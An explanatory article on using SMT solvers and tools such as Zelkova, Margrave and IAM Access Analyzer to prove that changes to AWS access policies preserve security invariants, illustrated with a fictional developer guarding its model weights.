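# Automated reasoning to check that changes to access policy preserve security invariants

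## What does it mean to prove something about an access policy?

An access policy is a set of allow and deny statements that determines which requests to a computer system succeed. Organisations that rent storage and computing from a cloud provider write these policies for almost everything they keep there, and they edit them often as staff and services change. Any edit can grant access by mistake. Automated reasoning can catch such mistakes by proof. One program translates the policy into a logical formula, and another, called a solver, either proves that no request can break a given rule or finds a request that does. A rule about access that must stay true after every policy change is called an *invariant*.

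Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has used the method at scale for years. Amazon launched its Automated Reasoning Group in 2016, and Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* reports that the group's production services handle billions of queries a day. This figure is Amazon's own and covers more than access policies. Whether the method could protect something as valuable as the weights of an advanced AI model depends on exactly what such a proof establishes.

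### Ana, Ben and Serve

A fictional AI developer keeps the weights of its best model in a storage bucket on AWS. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a full copy can run the model without the developer's consent. The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, so the bucket holds only ciphertext. Reading the weights therefore requires permission for both GetObject on the bucket, to fetch the file, and Decrypt in AWS's key management service, to use the key. Three principals hold some part of this access.

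| Principal | GetObject on the weights bucket | Decrypt with the weights key |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no |
| Ben | no | yes |
| Serve | yes | yes |

A principal is an identity that can make requests, such as a user, a role, a service or a software agent. It need not correspond to one person. Ana might have two user accounts, and many programs can act as Serve, because an AWS role is an identity that other principals take on temporarily. The developer's servers use the Serve role to load the model, so it has to be able to read the weights. Neither Ana nor Ben can read them alone, because Ana can get only the encrypted file and Ben has only the key. The developer wants a guarantee that no single principal except Serve can read the weights.

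An employee who can edit policy can gain access without breaking in. One added line in the right place gives Ana the half she lacks, and the edit may look like routine maintenance. In AWS, such edits are themselves requests that a policy can permit. AWS's *How IAM works* mentions changing a user group's membership alongside launching a server or deleting a bucket.

### How AWS decides a request

When Ana downloads the file, AWS receives a request that specifies the principal (Ana), the action (GetObject) and the resource (the file in its bucket). AWS also gathers a context, which includes facts such as the source address, the time and whether she signed in with a second factor. A policy statement has an effect, either allow or deny. It also lists principals, actions and resources, and may include a condition, which is a test on the context. The statement applies to a request only if the request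 matches all three lists and meets any condition.

AWS's *Processing the request context* gives an example of a statement that allows a principal to create one particular bucket if the principal has a department tag with the value 123. A request to create the bucket from a principal with that tag matches the statement. A request to delete the bucket does not match, and neither does a request to create it from a principal whose department tag is 321 or who has no department tag. The missing tag fails this kind of test, which matters because some other operators treat a missing value as a match.

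AWS denies every request by default. A matching allow statement permits the request unless a deny statement also matches, and the order of the statements makes no difference. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls the default refusal an *implicit* deny and a refusal caused by a matching deny statement an *explicit* deny. Adding an allow statement later can undo an implicit deny but not an explicit one. Both "no" entries in the table above are implicit denies, because no statement yet allows Ana to decrypt or Ben to download.

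Every AWS account has a root user, the login that created the account, and this user is an exception to the default. AWS notes that the root user starts with full access, so any claim about what "no single principal" can do must take it into account.

For a single policy with allow statements A₁ to Aₘ and deny statements D₁ to Dₙ, a request r succeeds exactly when the following is true:

(A₁(r) or … or Aₘ(r)) and not (D₁(r) or … or Dₙ(r))

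A policy is a function that takes a request, including its context, and returns allow or deny. The policy language has no loops, and the context stays fixed while AWS decides a request, so the same policy and request always give the same result.

It often helps to picture a policy as the set of requests it allows. Adding an allow statement can only enlarge this set, and adding a deny statement can only shrink it, though either may leave it unchanged. Deleting a deny statement can enlarge the set, so an edit that only removes text can grant new access, and a reviewer who looks only for added allow statements will miss it.

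### Why lists and patterns fall short

Given such a function, checking an invariant by trying every request is intractable, as some AWS customers quickly found when they attempted it, according to Backes, Bolignano and colleagues in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. The newer internet addressing scheme alone allows 2¹²⁸ source addresses. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, by Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), cites a figure of about a billion for the decisions that AWS's authorisation engine has to make each second. Even at that rate, trying one request from each address would take about 10²² years, without varying the principal, the file name or the time of day. Testing a few chosen requests is easy and useful, but it leaves all the others unchecked.

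Another approach is to search the policy's text for suspicious patterns, most often the wildcard `*` in the list of principals, which stands for anyone. Backes and colleagues describe two policies that this search can't tell apart. Both govern a message queue, and both let any principal send messages to it on condition that the message comes from one named source. The first policy checks this with a plain equality test, so only messages from the named source get in. The second puts the prefix `ForAllValues` before the same test, which makes the test pass when a request names no source, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out.

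A search for wildcards flags both policies, so it raises a false alarm about the harmless one. Suppose an engineer, to avoid such false alarms, makes the search ignore wildcards that come with a condition on the source. The search then passes both policies, including the one that is open to the world. Adding more patterns can fix this case, but each pattern covers only what its writer thought of. The effect of a statement depends on the exact meaning of its operators and on every deny statement that overlaps with it.

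### What a solver does

A solver analyzes the meaning of a policy instead of trying requests one at a time. AWS uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Niemetz, Preiner and Barrett (2022), in *Murxla*, describe the underlying problem as determining whether some assignment of values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. If so, the formula is *satisfiable* and the solver can supply the values; otherwise, it is *unsatisfiable*. The "theories" are sets of rules about particular kinds of data. For access policies, All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* lists constants, strings, regular expressions (patterns that text may match), dates and internet addresses.

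Two address ranges from Backes and colleagues illustrate the difference between unsatisfiable and satisfiable formulas. One range contains the 256 addresses that begin 11.22.33, and the other contains the 65,536 addresses that begin 11.22. The formula "the address begins 11.22.33 and does not begin 11.22" is unsatisfiable. A solver can establish this without checking individual addresses, because fixing the first three numbers also fixes the first two. The formula with the ranges swapped, "the address begins 11.22 and does not begin 11.22.33", is satisfiable, since it is true of 11.22.40.1, for example.

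Proving an invariant works the same way. The formula describes a violation, in which the policy allows a request r that the invariant forbids. Its variables are the parts of the request, namely the principal, the action, the resource and the context. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver has found a specific request that violates the invariant. If it is unsatisfiable, no such request exists, even across all 2¹²⁸ addresses. This is what it means to prove something about a policy, and Zelkova, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues built, relies on this method. In practice, Zelkova can also return "unknown" when it cannot handle a construct or the solvers run out of time. That result is not evidence that the invariant holds.

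An "unsatisfiable" result is useful only if the analysis is sound, meaning that it never reports an invariant as holding when the invariant fails in its model. Searching for patterns is unsound, as the message queue example shows. Some methods that use a solver are also unsound. Backes and colleagues point to earlier work by Hughes and Bultan, who translated policies in another language, XACML, into logic but analysed them only within fixed bounds. If the only violations lie beyond those bounds, the analysis misses them and wrongly reports that the invariant holds.

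Soundness only rules out wrongly approving a policy, so a tool that rejected every policy would be sound but useless. A solver-based check is valuable because it is sound and still passes most policies that satisfy the invariant. When it reports a counterexample, users can confirm it by sending the request to the real system and seeing whether it succeeds. They have no comparable test for an "unsatisfiable" result, so they have to trust the solver and the translation from policy to formula.

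The words "in its model" also matter, because the proof is about the formula, and the formula is someone's account of how AWS behaves. AWS concedes on its security blog that automated reasoning is not perfect, because it still depends on assumptions. Barnett and colleagues define "sound" more strictly, requiring the model to also agree with the engine that AWS actually runs.

### Absolute and relative invariants

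Two kinds of invariant are common. An *absolute* invariant sets a fixed limit on access. For the fictional developer, one such limit might be that only Ana and Serve may perform GetObject on the weights bucket. A *relative* invariant requires that the new policy allow nothing that the old one did not. In both cases, the requests that the proposed policy allows must form a subset of a reference set, defined by either the fixed limit or the old policy. The solver looks for an allowed request outside that set.

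The relative and absolute checks can give different results for the same edit. Suppose the developer lets Ana read a second bucket that holds public documentation. The relative check fails because the new policy allows access that the old one didn't, while the absolute check on the weights passes. Suppose instead that an old mistake already lets Ben download the weights, and someone makes a harmless edit elsewhere in the policy. The relative check passes because the edit allows no new access, but the absolute check fails, with Ben's download as the counterexample, and will keep failing until somebody fixes the mistake.

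Relative checks don't require anyone to write a specification. If each version of a policy allows no more than the one before it, then the hundredth allows no more than the first, and a single absolute check on the first would cover them all. But every working organisation needs to grant new access at some point, so a strict relative rule will eventually block legitimate work. An absolute rule allows that work, but someone has to decide in advance what must never happen and state it correctly. For model weights that effort seems worthwhile, because the list of principals who need access to them should be short.

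Limits can also specify the access a policy must allow. Backes and colleagues also check availability, for instance that a particular user *can* perform a particular action. A policy that denied Serve access to the developer's own weights would satisfy every upper limit, but the developer couldn't offer its product.

### The policies behind one decision

So far each proof has concerned one policy. In AWS several usually apply to the same request, and they come in types that differ in where they attach and in whether they can grant anything. AWS counts nine types in all. Five of them matter most for the weights:

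- An identity-based policy attaches to a user, a group or a role and grants permissions to it.
- A resource-based policy attaches to a resource, such as a bucket, and grants access to the principals it names, in the same account or in others.
- A permissions boundary sets the most that identity-based policies can grant to one user or role, and grants nothing itself.
- A service control policy sets the most that users and roles in an organisation's accounts can do, and grants nothing itself.
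- A resource control policy sets the most that anyone can do to the resources in those accounts, and grants nothing itself.

An explicit deny in any of these overrides an allow in any other, but the rules for combining allows are less simple. Suppose that the bucket, the key and all three principals belong to one account. Ana's right to download can then come from either her own identity-based policy or the bucket's policy. But AWS (2025) lists key policies among the exceptions that must explicitly allow access, so Ben's right to decrypt always depends on the key's policy. A check that covered only the policies attached to Ana and Ben would miss the key policy, which affects who can read the weights.

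## How does a solver prove that one policy stays within a bound?

Zelkova's basic operation checks whether policy Q allows every request that policy P allows. When P is a proposed bucket or key policy and Q is the limit, a positive answer proves that the proposal stays within the limit. Backes and colleagues published the method in 2018.

### From statements to a formula

Zelkova translates each policy statement into a formula, which is true when the request's principal, action and resource each equal one of the entries listed in the statement and the context satisfies every condition. It then combines these into a single formula that is true when at least one allow statement matches the request and no deny statement does.

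A condition has an operator, a key and a list of values. The key is the name of a fact in the context, such as the source address. With an ordinary operator, the condition becomes "the key is present, and its value passes the operator's test against at least one listed value". A separate true-or-false variable records whether the key is present, because a request may omit it.

Combining the statements gives one formula for P and one for Q, and the claim to prove is "P implies Q". This claim is false only for a request that makes P true and Q false. So "P implies Q" is valid, meaning true of every request, exactly when "P and not Q" is unsatisfiable. Solvers search for values that make a formula true, so "P and not Q" suits them.

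A request can fall outside the bound in two ways. Either none of Q's allow statements match it, or one of Q's deny statements does.

### Students, teaching assistants and an exam

Backes and colleagues work through an example in which a university course keeps an exam and its answers in a bucket called cs240. They compare two policies for the bucket, where "tas" stands for the teaching assistants.

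| Policy | Effect | Principal | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | allow | students | GetObject | cs240/Exam.pdf |
| X | allow | tas | GetObject | cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf |
| Y | allow | * | GetObject | cs240/* |
| Y | deny | students | GetObject | cs240/Answer.pdf |

Both policies let students read the exam but not the answers, so a hurried reviewer might think they express the same rule.

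To test whether X stays within Y, the solver looks for a request that X allows and Y does not. X allows only two kinds of request. The first is a student downloading the exam. Y's allow statement matches this request because the file's name begins with cs240/, and Y's deny statement covers only the answers. The second is a teaching assistant downloading either file. Y's allow statement matches again, and its deny statement covers only students. Y allows both kinds of request, so "X and not Y" is unsatisfiable and X stays within Y.

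In the other direction, "Y and not X" is satisfiable. For example, it is true for a request with the principal "visitor", the action GetObject and the resource cs240/Answer.pdf. Y's allow statement matches because the asterisk stands for anyone, and its deny statement does not match because the principal is not "students". X has no statement that covers a visitor. Y therefore lets anyone except the principal "students" download the answers, including a student who signs in under another name. It also lets students and teaching assistants download everything else in the bucket, such as ClassRoster.pdf.

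"Students" and "tas" are different strings in the formula, and each request has one principal, so the solver never checks the case of a teaching assistant who is also taking the course.

When Zelkova compares one policy with another, it reports one of four results. The first policy is equivalent to the second if each stays within the other, less permissive if only the first stays within the second, more permissive if only the second stays within the first, and incomparable if neither does. When a solver finds "Y and not X" satisfiable, it has values that satisfy the formula, but in 2018 Zelkova reported only the result of the comparison and did not yet turn those values into a concrete request for the user. Backes and colleagues listed this as future work.

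### A bound written as a policy

The limit Q is written in the same language as P, so a security team doesn't have to learn a second one. In the university example, the administrators want to allow downloads from the department's buckets only when the request comes from the university's own virtual private cloud (VPC), vpc-111bbb222. They express this as a policy with two allow statements. The first lets anyone perform GetObject on any resource if the request comes from that VPC. The second lets anyone perform any other action, such as uploading a file or listing a bucket, on any resource without conditions.

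The second statement of this policy allows every request except downloads. That makes the policy too permissive to attach to a real bucket, but it confines the comparison to downloads. Since the first statement allows downloads from inside the VPC, any request that P allows and the bound doesn't must be a download from outside it. Every counterexample therefore breaks the administrators' rule. Policy Y fails because it lets a visitor download files from home. Without the second statement, the bound would also forbid uploads and listings, and most working policies would fail for reasons unrelated to the rule.

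The fictional AI developer could write the limit on its weights bucket in the same form. The first statement would let Ana and Serve perform GetObject on the weights, and the second would let anyone perform any action other than GetObject.

Some mistakes in the second statement are easier to notice than others. If its list omits a harmless action, the check rejects safe policies and somebody complains. If the list contains the pattern `Get*`, which also covers GetObject, the bound allows the downloads that the developer wanted to restrict. Every proposed policy then passes, so nobody has a reason to look again.

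A lower limit uses the same check with the policies swapped. To prove that Serve can still read the file, the developer writes a policy that allows only that request and checks that this policy stays within the proposed one. In 2018, Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, already used Zelkova in this way to confirm, when a customer joined, that the customer's policy granted the permissions GuardDuty needed.

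### Patterns, letter case and addresses

The formula for a statement requires the resource to "equal" an entry in a list, but an entry such as cs240/* is a pattern rather than a file name. In AWS policies, an asterisk stands for any number of characters and a question mark stands for exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns into tests of whether a string begins with, ends with or contains given text.

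| Pattern | Translation |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam" |
| `*240/*Exam` | contains "240/" and ends with "Exam" |
| `ab*bc` | begins with "ab", ends with "bc" and is not "abc" |

The exception in the last row is necessary because abc begins with ab and ends with bc, but uses the same b for both. The pattern requires two separate b's, so the shortest string that matches it is abbc.

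Leaving out such an exception could make a proof invalid. Suppose Zelkova treated `abc` as a match for `ab*bc`. If the pattern were in one of P's allow statements, P would appear to allow a request that it actually denies, and the worst result would be a false alarm. If the pattern were in one of P's deny statements, P would appear to deny a request that it actually allows, and the solver could wrongly report that P stays within the bound. In Q the effects would be reversed. No single approximation is cautious in the allow and deny statements of both policies, so translating patterns exactly is safest.

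Tests for what a string begins with, ends with and contains can't express the order of the substrings it contains. For the pattern `a*b*c*d`, they would require a string to begin with `a`, contain `b` and `c`, and end with `d`. The string `acbd` passes all of these tests but doesn't match the pattern, because its `b` comes after its `c`. For patterns with more than two asterisks or any question mark, Zelkova switches to regular expressions, which preserve order but can be much harder for a solver.

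Letter case can force the same switch. Some operators are case-sensitive and others ignore case. When every test on a key ignores case, Zelkova converts the policy's values to lower case. Backes and colleagues show why this fails when a policy mixes the two kinds of operator. Their example requires a file prefix to equal "UpLoads" exactly and to equal "Uploads" with case ignored. A request with the prefix "UpLoads" passes both tests. If Zelkova changed the second value to "uploads" and compared it exactly, no string could pass both, and the formula would leave out a request that AWS allows. Zelkova instead turns the second test into the regular expression `[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]`, which matches each letter in either case.

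Internet addresses are simpler. An address of the older type is a row of 32 bits, which the solver handles as a bit vector. The range 11.22.33.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits and leaves the last eight free. In hexadecimal notation, Zelkova writes the range as

(address & FFFFFF00) = 0B162100

The operation & keeps the 24 address bits where the mask FFFFFF00 has a 1 and sets the others to 0. The wider range 11.22.0.0/16 uses the mask FFFF0000 and the value 0B160000, so membership in it depends on only the first 16 of those bits.

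The policy language has comparisons for numbers but no arithmetic, and no way to relate numbers to text, such as by measuring the length of a string. These omissions help keep the formulas within a class that solvers can in principle always decide.

### When a request leaves a value out

An ordinary condition requires its key to be present and the key's value to pass a test. With the suffix `IfExists`, the value must pass the test only if the key is present. The prefix `ForAllValues` has the same effect for the message queue described earlier, whose only permitted source is mytopic. The operator `ArnEquals` compares Amazon resource names, the identifiers that AWS gives to resources.

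| Source in the request | `ArnEquals` | `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` |
|---|---|---|
| mytopic | true | true |
| another source | false | false |
| none | false | true |

In the last row, the claim "if the request has a source, the source is mytopic" is *vacuously* true because the request has no source. Zelkova's built-in check for queues that are open to the world classifies both versions correctly. A containment check with the `ForAllValues` version as P and the plain version as Q would also reveal the difference. The counterexample is a message that names no source, sent by any principal.

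The university's VPC rule is vulnerable to the same mistake. Suppose a bucket policy allows downloads on the condition `StringEqualsIfExists`, with the university's VPC as the value. A request from the public internet has no VPC identifier, so it passes the condition, even though the condition appears to restrict downloads to one network. The administrators' bound catches the error because it uses plain `StringEquals`, which requires the identifier to be present. If they had also written `IfExists` in the bound, both policies would allow the download and the check would pass. Using one language for policies and bounds saves effort, but anyone who misunderstands an operator can make the same mistake in both.

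### A hard problem with mostly easy cases

Wildcards make containment hard in theory. Backes and colleagues classify it as PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. No known method solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Even very small policies can hurt a solver's performance. *CloudSec* (2023) presents an independent tool that, like Zelkova, translates policies into formulas for SMT solvers. It reports sudden drops in the performance of two leading solvers, Z3 and cvc5, and introduces the problem with two one-line policies. One allows every path that begins with /sys1 and the other allows every path that begins with a slash, so a person can see immediately that the first stays within the second.

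Most policies that AWS customers write turned out to be easy to check. In 2018 Backes and colleagues timed a million randomly chosen questions, and Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. That time included reading the policies, translating them and writing out the result. Other programs then called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. It originally ran Z3, CVC4 and Z3Automata, AWS's own extension of Z3. Backes and colleagues counted how often each solver was fastest on a million unsatisfiable checks and a million satisfiable ones.

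| Result | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Satisfiable | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

Z3Automata is worth maintaining even though it won only 525 times out of two million, because it often won on checks that the other two solvers would never have finished. The other two also fail to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because any string that matches the first pattern starts with `a` and then contains at least three `b`s, the last at the end, which is all the second pattern requires.

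Z3Automata turns each pattern into an automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It can combine two automata into a third that accepts exactly the strings that match one pattern but not the other, and then check whether the third accepts any strings. The method's weakness is that combining automata can multiply their numbers of states.

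Its value in the first row is zero because a solver needs only one group of contradictory constraints to prove a formula unsatisfiable, and in the authors' experience the contradiction always lay among the simple constraints. To show that a formula is satisfiable, the solver must find values that meet every constraint, including the difficult patterns.

Backes and colleagues found that both Z3 and CVC4 were very sensitive to how a formula is written. A slight change could turn a problem they solved quickly into one they never finished. Small changes can therefore determine whether Zelkova gives a verdict or returns "unknown", so whoever relies on the check needs a rule for handling "unknown".

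### Findings that need no bound

A containment check requires a written bound, and AWS concluded that most customers would never write one. IAM Access Analyzer, a service that makes Zelkova available to ordinary customers, therefore first lists who has access, and a person then decides which entries are acceptable. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* introduces the algorithm that produces these lists and calls each entry a finding.

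Suppose the policy on the weights bucket lets account 1 download from anywhere and lets account 2 download only from the office network. The algorithm collects the two accounts and one network that the policy mentions. It begins with the broadest description, "any account, any network", and uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that fits this description but no narrower one, such as a download by a third account from some other network. The policy allows no such request, so the algorithm narrows the description one field at a time.

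The algorithm reports "account 1, any network" as the first finding because it includes such a request, a download from outside the office. "Account 2, any network" includes no such request, so the algorithm narrows it again to "account 2, office network", which becomes the second finding. "Any account, office network" adds nothing new. The user sees two short descriptions instead of a list of requests too long to read.

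The findings are sound, meaning that every request the policy allows falls under at least one of them. A finding may cover some requests that a deny statement blocks, because AWS prefers short descriptions to exact ones full of exceptions. According to *Stratified Abstraction*, the method takes less than a second per finding.

A list like this would be a good way to find unexpected access to the model weights before writing a bound. It doesn't stop a bad change by itself, because someone still has to read and judge the findings.

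### Later solvers

Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that cvc5, the successor to CVC4, receives about a billion calls a day across several applications, including Access Analyzer. AWS originally planned to replace CVC4 with cvc5 in Zelkova. In tests, an early version of cvc5 solved some queries on which CVC4 timed out, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. AWS worked with the solver's developers to improve a later version, then added it to Zelkova's set of solvers and kept CVC4. This caution was justified because an upgrade that makes one old query time out can change the verdict on a policy that nobody has edited.

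*Solving String Constraints Using SAT*, by Lotz, Goel and colleagues from Kiel University and AWS, presents nfa2sat, a solver that searches for strings up to a limited length. It raises its limits whenever it finds no solution, whereas Hughes and Bultan's analysis uses fixed bounds. It reports "unsatisfiable" only when the limits are high enough that, if any solution existed, one would lie within them.

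At each step, nfa2sat translates the search into true-or-false logic, for which very efficient solvers exist. A direct translation would be too large because the standard alphabet for string solvers has 196,608 characters. Lotz and colleagues prove that the characters in the formula, plus one spare character for each string variable, are enough. Characters that don't appear in the formula are interchangeable, and the spare ones allow two variables to differ.

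Researchers tested nfa2sat on 29,599 string problems from academic and industrial sources, with a limit of 1,200 seconds for each. Z3 alone solved 29,413 and nfa2sat alone solved 29,327. Together they solved all but 20, and the total time fell from about 79 hours for Z3 alone to about 8 hours. The combination works well because nfa2sat tends to be faster on satisfiable problems and Z3 on unsatisfiable ones. In a policy check, this would make nfa2sat better at finding violations and Z3 better at proving that there are none, although the test problems were not limited to access policies.

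By 2024 nfa2sat was one of Zelkova's solvers, and its inability to combine arithmetic with text constraints had become a problem. One AWS check depends on whether a policy accepts requests from more than 2²⁴ internet addresses, about 16.8 million, and SMT solvers are not designed to count solutions. In *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) solve this counting problem by grouping addresses that the policy treats alike.

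In part of their example, Alice may make requests from addresses that begin with 14 or 15, and Bob from addresses that begin with 20 or 21. A deny statement blocks every address that begins with 14. The addresses therefore fall into three classes: those that begin with 14, those that begin with 15, and those that begin with 20 or 21. The solver tests one address from each class, and the policy accepts requests from the second and third. These contain 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ addresses, about 50 million in total, so the policy exceeds the limit. For nfa2sat, a variant of the method works out in advance which combinations of classes exceed the limit, so the solver doesn't have to add. The check took less than three seconds on 99.999% of 700,000 policies that contained internet addresses. *s2s* (Lotz, 2025) describes a newer solver that also translates everything into true-or-false logic but can handle arithmetic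 on the lengths of strings.

Adding solvers makes "unknown" rarer, but because Zelkova accepts the first answer, an error in any one solver can produce a false verdict. Users cannot test an "unsatisfiable" answer on the real system, but a solver can supply a written proof that a separate program verifies. AWS wanted cvc5 partly because it supports such proofs. Lotz and colleagues note that checkable proofs are already routine for true-or-false logic, but one would also have to prove that the translation from strings is correct. These proofs do not cover the earlier translation from policy to formula. Zelkova is not open source, as *CloudSec* points out, so an AI developer that relies on it has to trust AWS to do that step correctly.

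## How can a tool show what a policy change opens?

Many policy changes are made without a written bound to check them against. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a typical case. A company finds sensitive information on its public web page, and an administrator hurriedly edits the policy. The information disappears from the page, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. The paper's tool, Margrave, compares the old policy with the new one and lists the requests whose outcome differs. This comparison, called change-impact analysis, works even if nobody has stated what the policy should do.

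### Margrave's comparison

Margrave reads policies written in XACML, in which a request is a collection of attribute values, such as the role "student" or the action "assign". It turns each policy into a decision diagram, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no checks for individual values. Each path ends in permit, deny or "not applicable" (no rule covers the request). A fourth outcome marks combinations that the user has ruled out, such as a person who is both faculty and student. Margrave puts the checks in a fixed order, leaves out those that don't affect the outcome and stores identical parts of the diagram only once. A full table for a policy that mentions 50 values would need 2⁵⁰ rows.

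To compare two policies, Margrave follows the same answers through both diagrams at once and records the pair of outcomes it reaches, for example "not applicable before, permit after". Each policy has four possible outcomes, so there are sixteen possible pairs. The result is also a diagram, so the user can query it, for instance to confirm that an edit did not change access to final grades.

Fisler and colleagues demonstrate this on a university's grading policy. Faculty can assign and view both internal grades and external grades, the final ones students receive. An administrator then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight combinations that changed from "not applicable" to "permit". They cover assigning and viewing each kind of grade, with separate entries for assistants who are also students and those who aren't. Half of the eight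 involve external grades, which the edit was not supposed to affect. Once the administrator corrects the mistake, the list contains only internal grades.

A later edit lets faculty members' families take courses and receive grades. Some of the changes Margrave lists involve people who are also faculty, because a professor may be married to another professor. Such a person could both assign and receive grades. Fisler and colleagues conclude that a close reading of the lists would have revealed most of the errors their formal checks found. However, unlike a busy reviewer, they already knew what those errors were.

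They also applied Margrave to Continue, a web application for managing academic conference submissions and reviews. Its policy mentions 50 attribute values. Margrave took about two seconds to read the policy and 2 milliseconds to compare two versions of it. A separate check of twelve written properties found several violations, some caused by the translation into XACML and others apparently real bugs. For the version comparison, the case study gives only the speed and the size of the result, so it doesn't show whether the lists helped anyone find a mistake in working software.

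### Opened and closed requests

An AWS policy, taken alone, either allows a request or doesn't, so two formulas are enough to describe a change. "New and not old" is true of every request the change opens, and "old and not new" is true of every request it closes. Together they are the *semantic difference* between the versions. Checking whether each formula is satisfiable gives Zelkova's four results, with "narrower" for less permissive and "broader" for more permissive. *Quacky* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) sets them out in a table like this one.

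| | Closes nothing | Closes something |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens nothing** | equivalent | narrower |
| **Opens something** | broader | incomparable |

An incomparable change, which allows some new requests and blocks some old ones, can be as dangerous as one that only adds access. If an edit to the weights bucket's policy replaces Ana with Ben, who already has permission to decrypt, the number of principals who can download the weights stays the same, but Ben can now read them without anyone else's help.

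Two formulas record less than Margrave's sixteen pairs. Suppose a statement in the bucket's policy explicitly denies Ben's downloads, and someone deletes it. If no other statement in that policy allows Ben to download, the old and new versions allow the same requests, so they count as equivalent. In Margrave's terms, though, Ben's request has moved from "deny" to "not applicable". An allow statement in another policy can now take effect, and comparing single policies can't reveal this.

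Comparing the policies' text is a poor substitute for computing their semantic difference. Suppose the weights bucket also holds an older model, in folder 1, that the developer has released to the public and Ben may download. Here are the current policy and two proposed edits. Every statement allows GetObject.

| Version | Principal | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Ana, Serve | `weights/*` |
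| Current | Ben | `weights/1/*` |
| Edit A | Serve | `weights/*` |
| Edit A | Ana | `weights/*` |
| Edit A | Ana, Ben | `weights/1/*` |
| Edit B | Ana, Serve | `weights/*` |
| Edit B | Ben | `weights/*/*` |

Edit A changes every statement but has no effect, because Ana could already download everything in the bucket. Edit B replaces one character, the 1 in Ben's statement, and gives him access to every model in the bucket. A text comparison would show many changes for the harmless edit and one changed line for the dangerous one.

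People find it difficult to compare two versions of a policy. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, showed 41 graduate students and software engineers two policies with different text but the same effect, and asked which paths the change had added and removed. Only 18 participants correctly answered that it had added none, and only 16 that it had removed none.

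Edits that look permissive often have no effect. In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) took 29 policies from AWS's user forums and generated 546 variants with edits that usually loosen a policy, such as deleting a condition or replacing a list with a wildcard. Their results add up to 308 variants that were broader than the original, 156 equivalent, 50 narrower and 32 incomparable. The 156 appear to include one unedited copy of each original, which leaves 127 edited policies that allow exactly what the original did.

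### Access Analyzer's three checks

AWS customers can run these comparisons through IAM Access Analyzer, which offers three "custom policy checks" on a proposed policy. The last column of the table below shows the expected result for Edit B.

| Check | Input | PASS means that the policy allows | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | old policy, new policy, policy type | nothing that the old one didn't | FAIL |
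| CheckAccessNotGranted | policy, policy type, forbidden actions and resources | none of the forbidden access | FAIL |
| CheckNoPublicAccess | policy, resource type | no public access | PASS |

CheckNoNewAccess tests whether "new and not old" is satisfiable. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the new policy allows no new access, and FAIL means that it "might" allow some. The API has no third result for cases the solver can't decide, but the wording of FAIL is loose enough to include them. The response can identify the responsible statement and describe the reason, but it has no field for an example of a newly allowed request. A reviewer of Edit B would learn that Ben's statement is the problem but would still have to work out which files it opens.

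CheckAccessNotGranted checks a new policy without needing the old one. The user lists actions, resources or both. AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* explains that a list of actions alone means "at least one of" them, on any resource in the policy, so the check passes only if the policy allows none of them. AWS defines FAIL to mean that the policy might allow some or all of them.

For the weights, the developer wants to stop any principal from having both GetObject and Decrypt, but doesn't mind if a principal has only one. Under this reading of the list, a single list can't express that rule. If the developer lists both actions and checks a policy that gives Ana GetObject, the check fails, even though Ana can't decrypt anything.

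The list also cannot include principals. For Edit B, the developer might forbid GetObject on `weights/2/*`, the folder that holds the newest model. The edited bucket policy fails the check, but so does the current one, because it allows Ana and Serve to download that folder. The check is more useful on a policy attached to Ben, because any access that policy grants to the folder is a mistake.

With CheckNoPublicAccess, the user doesn't have to define "public". D'Antoni and colleagues explain that AWS's definition includes, among other conditions, a limit on how many internet addresses a policy may admit. Edit B passes because Ben is one named user, no matter how much he can now download. The check covers only certain types of resource and returns an error for any other, according to AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess*. The types listed in AWS's *check_no_public_access* include storage buckets, encryption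 keys and the policies that determine who may take on a role, so the check covers everything the fictional developer uses to protect the weights.

The first two checks accept only identity and resource policies and have no type for service control policies. They can also fail to return a verdict, for instance when the service can't process a policy or receives too many requests. Any system that acts on the results must not treat such an error as a PASS. According to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, AWS charges for each check for new access, and an optional button in the policy editor runs this check and highlights any statement that grants new access.

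### The previous version or a fixed reference

The "old" policy given to CheckNoNewAccess need not ever have been in force. AWS publishes sample reference policies that customers can submit in that field, and the check then tests whether the new policy grants any access that the reference doesn't. The same call can therefore check a relative invariant, by comparing against the previous policy, or an absolute one, by comparing against a fixed reference, and each check misses a different kind of drift.

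Comparing a policy with its previous version misses gradual growth in access. Suppose each month a team has a good reason to let one more engineer download the weights. The check fails each time, a reviewer approves the one new name, and the approved policy becomes the baseline for the next comparison. After two years, 24 more people can download the weights, and no reviewer has seen a change that added more than one. A fixed reference that named only Ana and Serve would have failed at the first addition.

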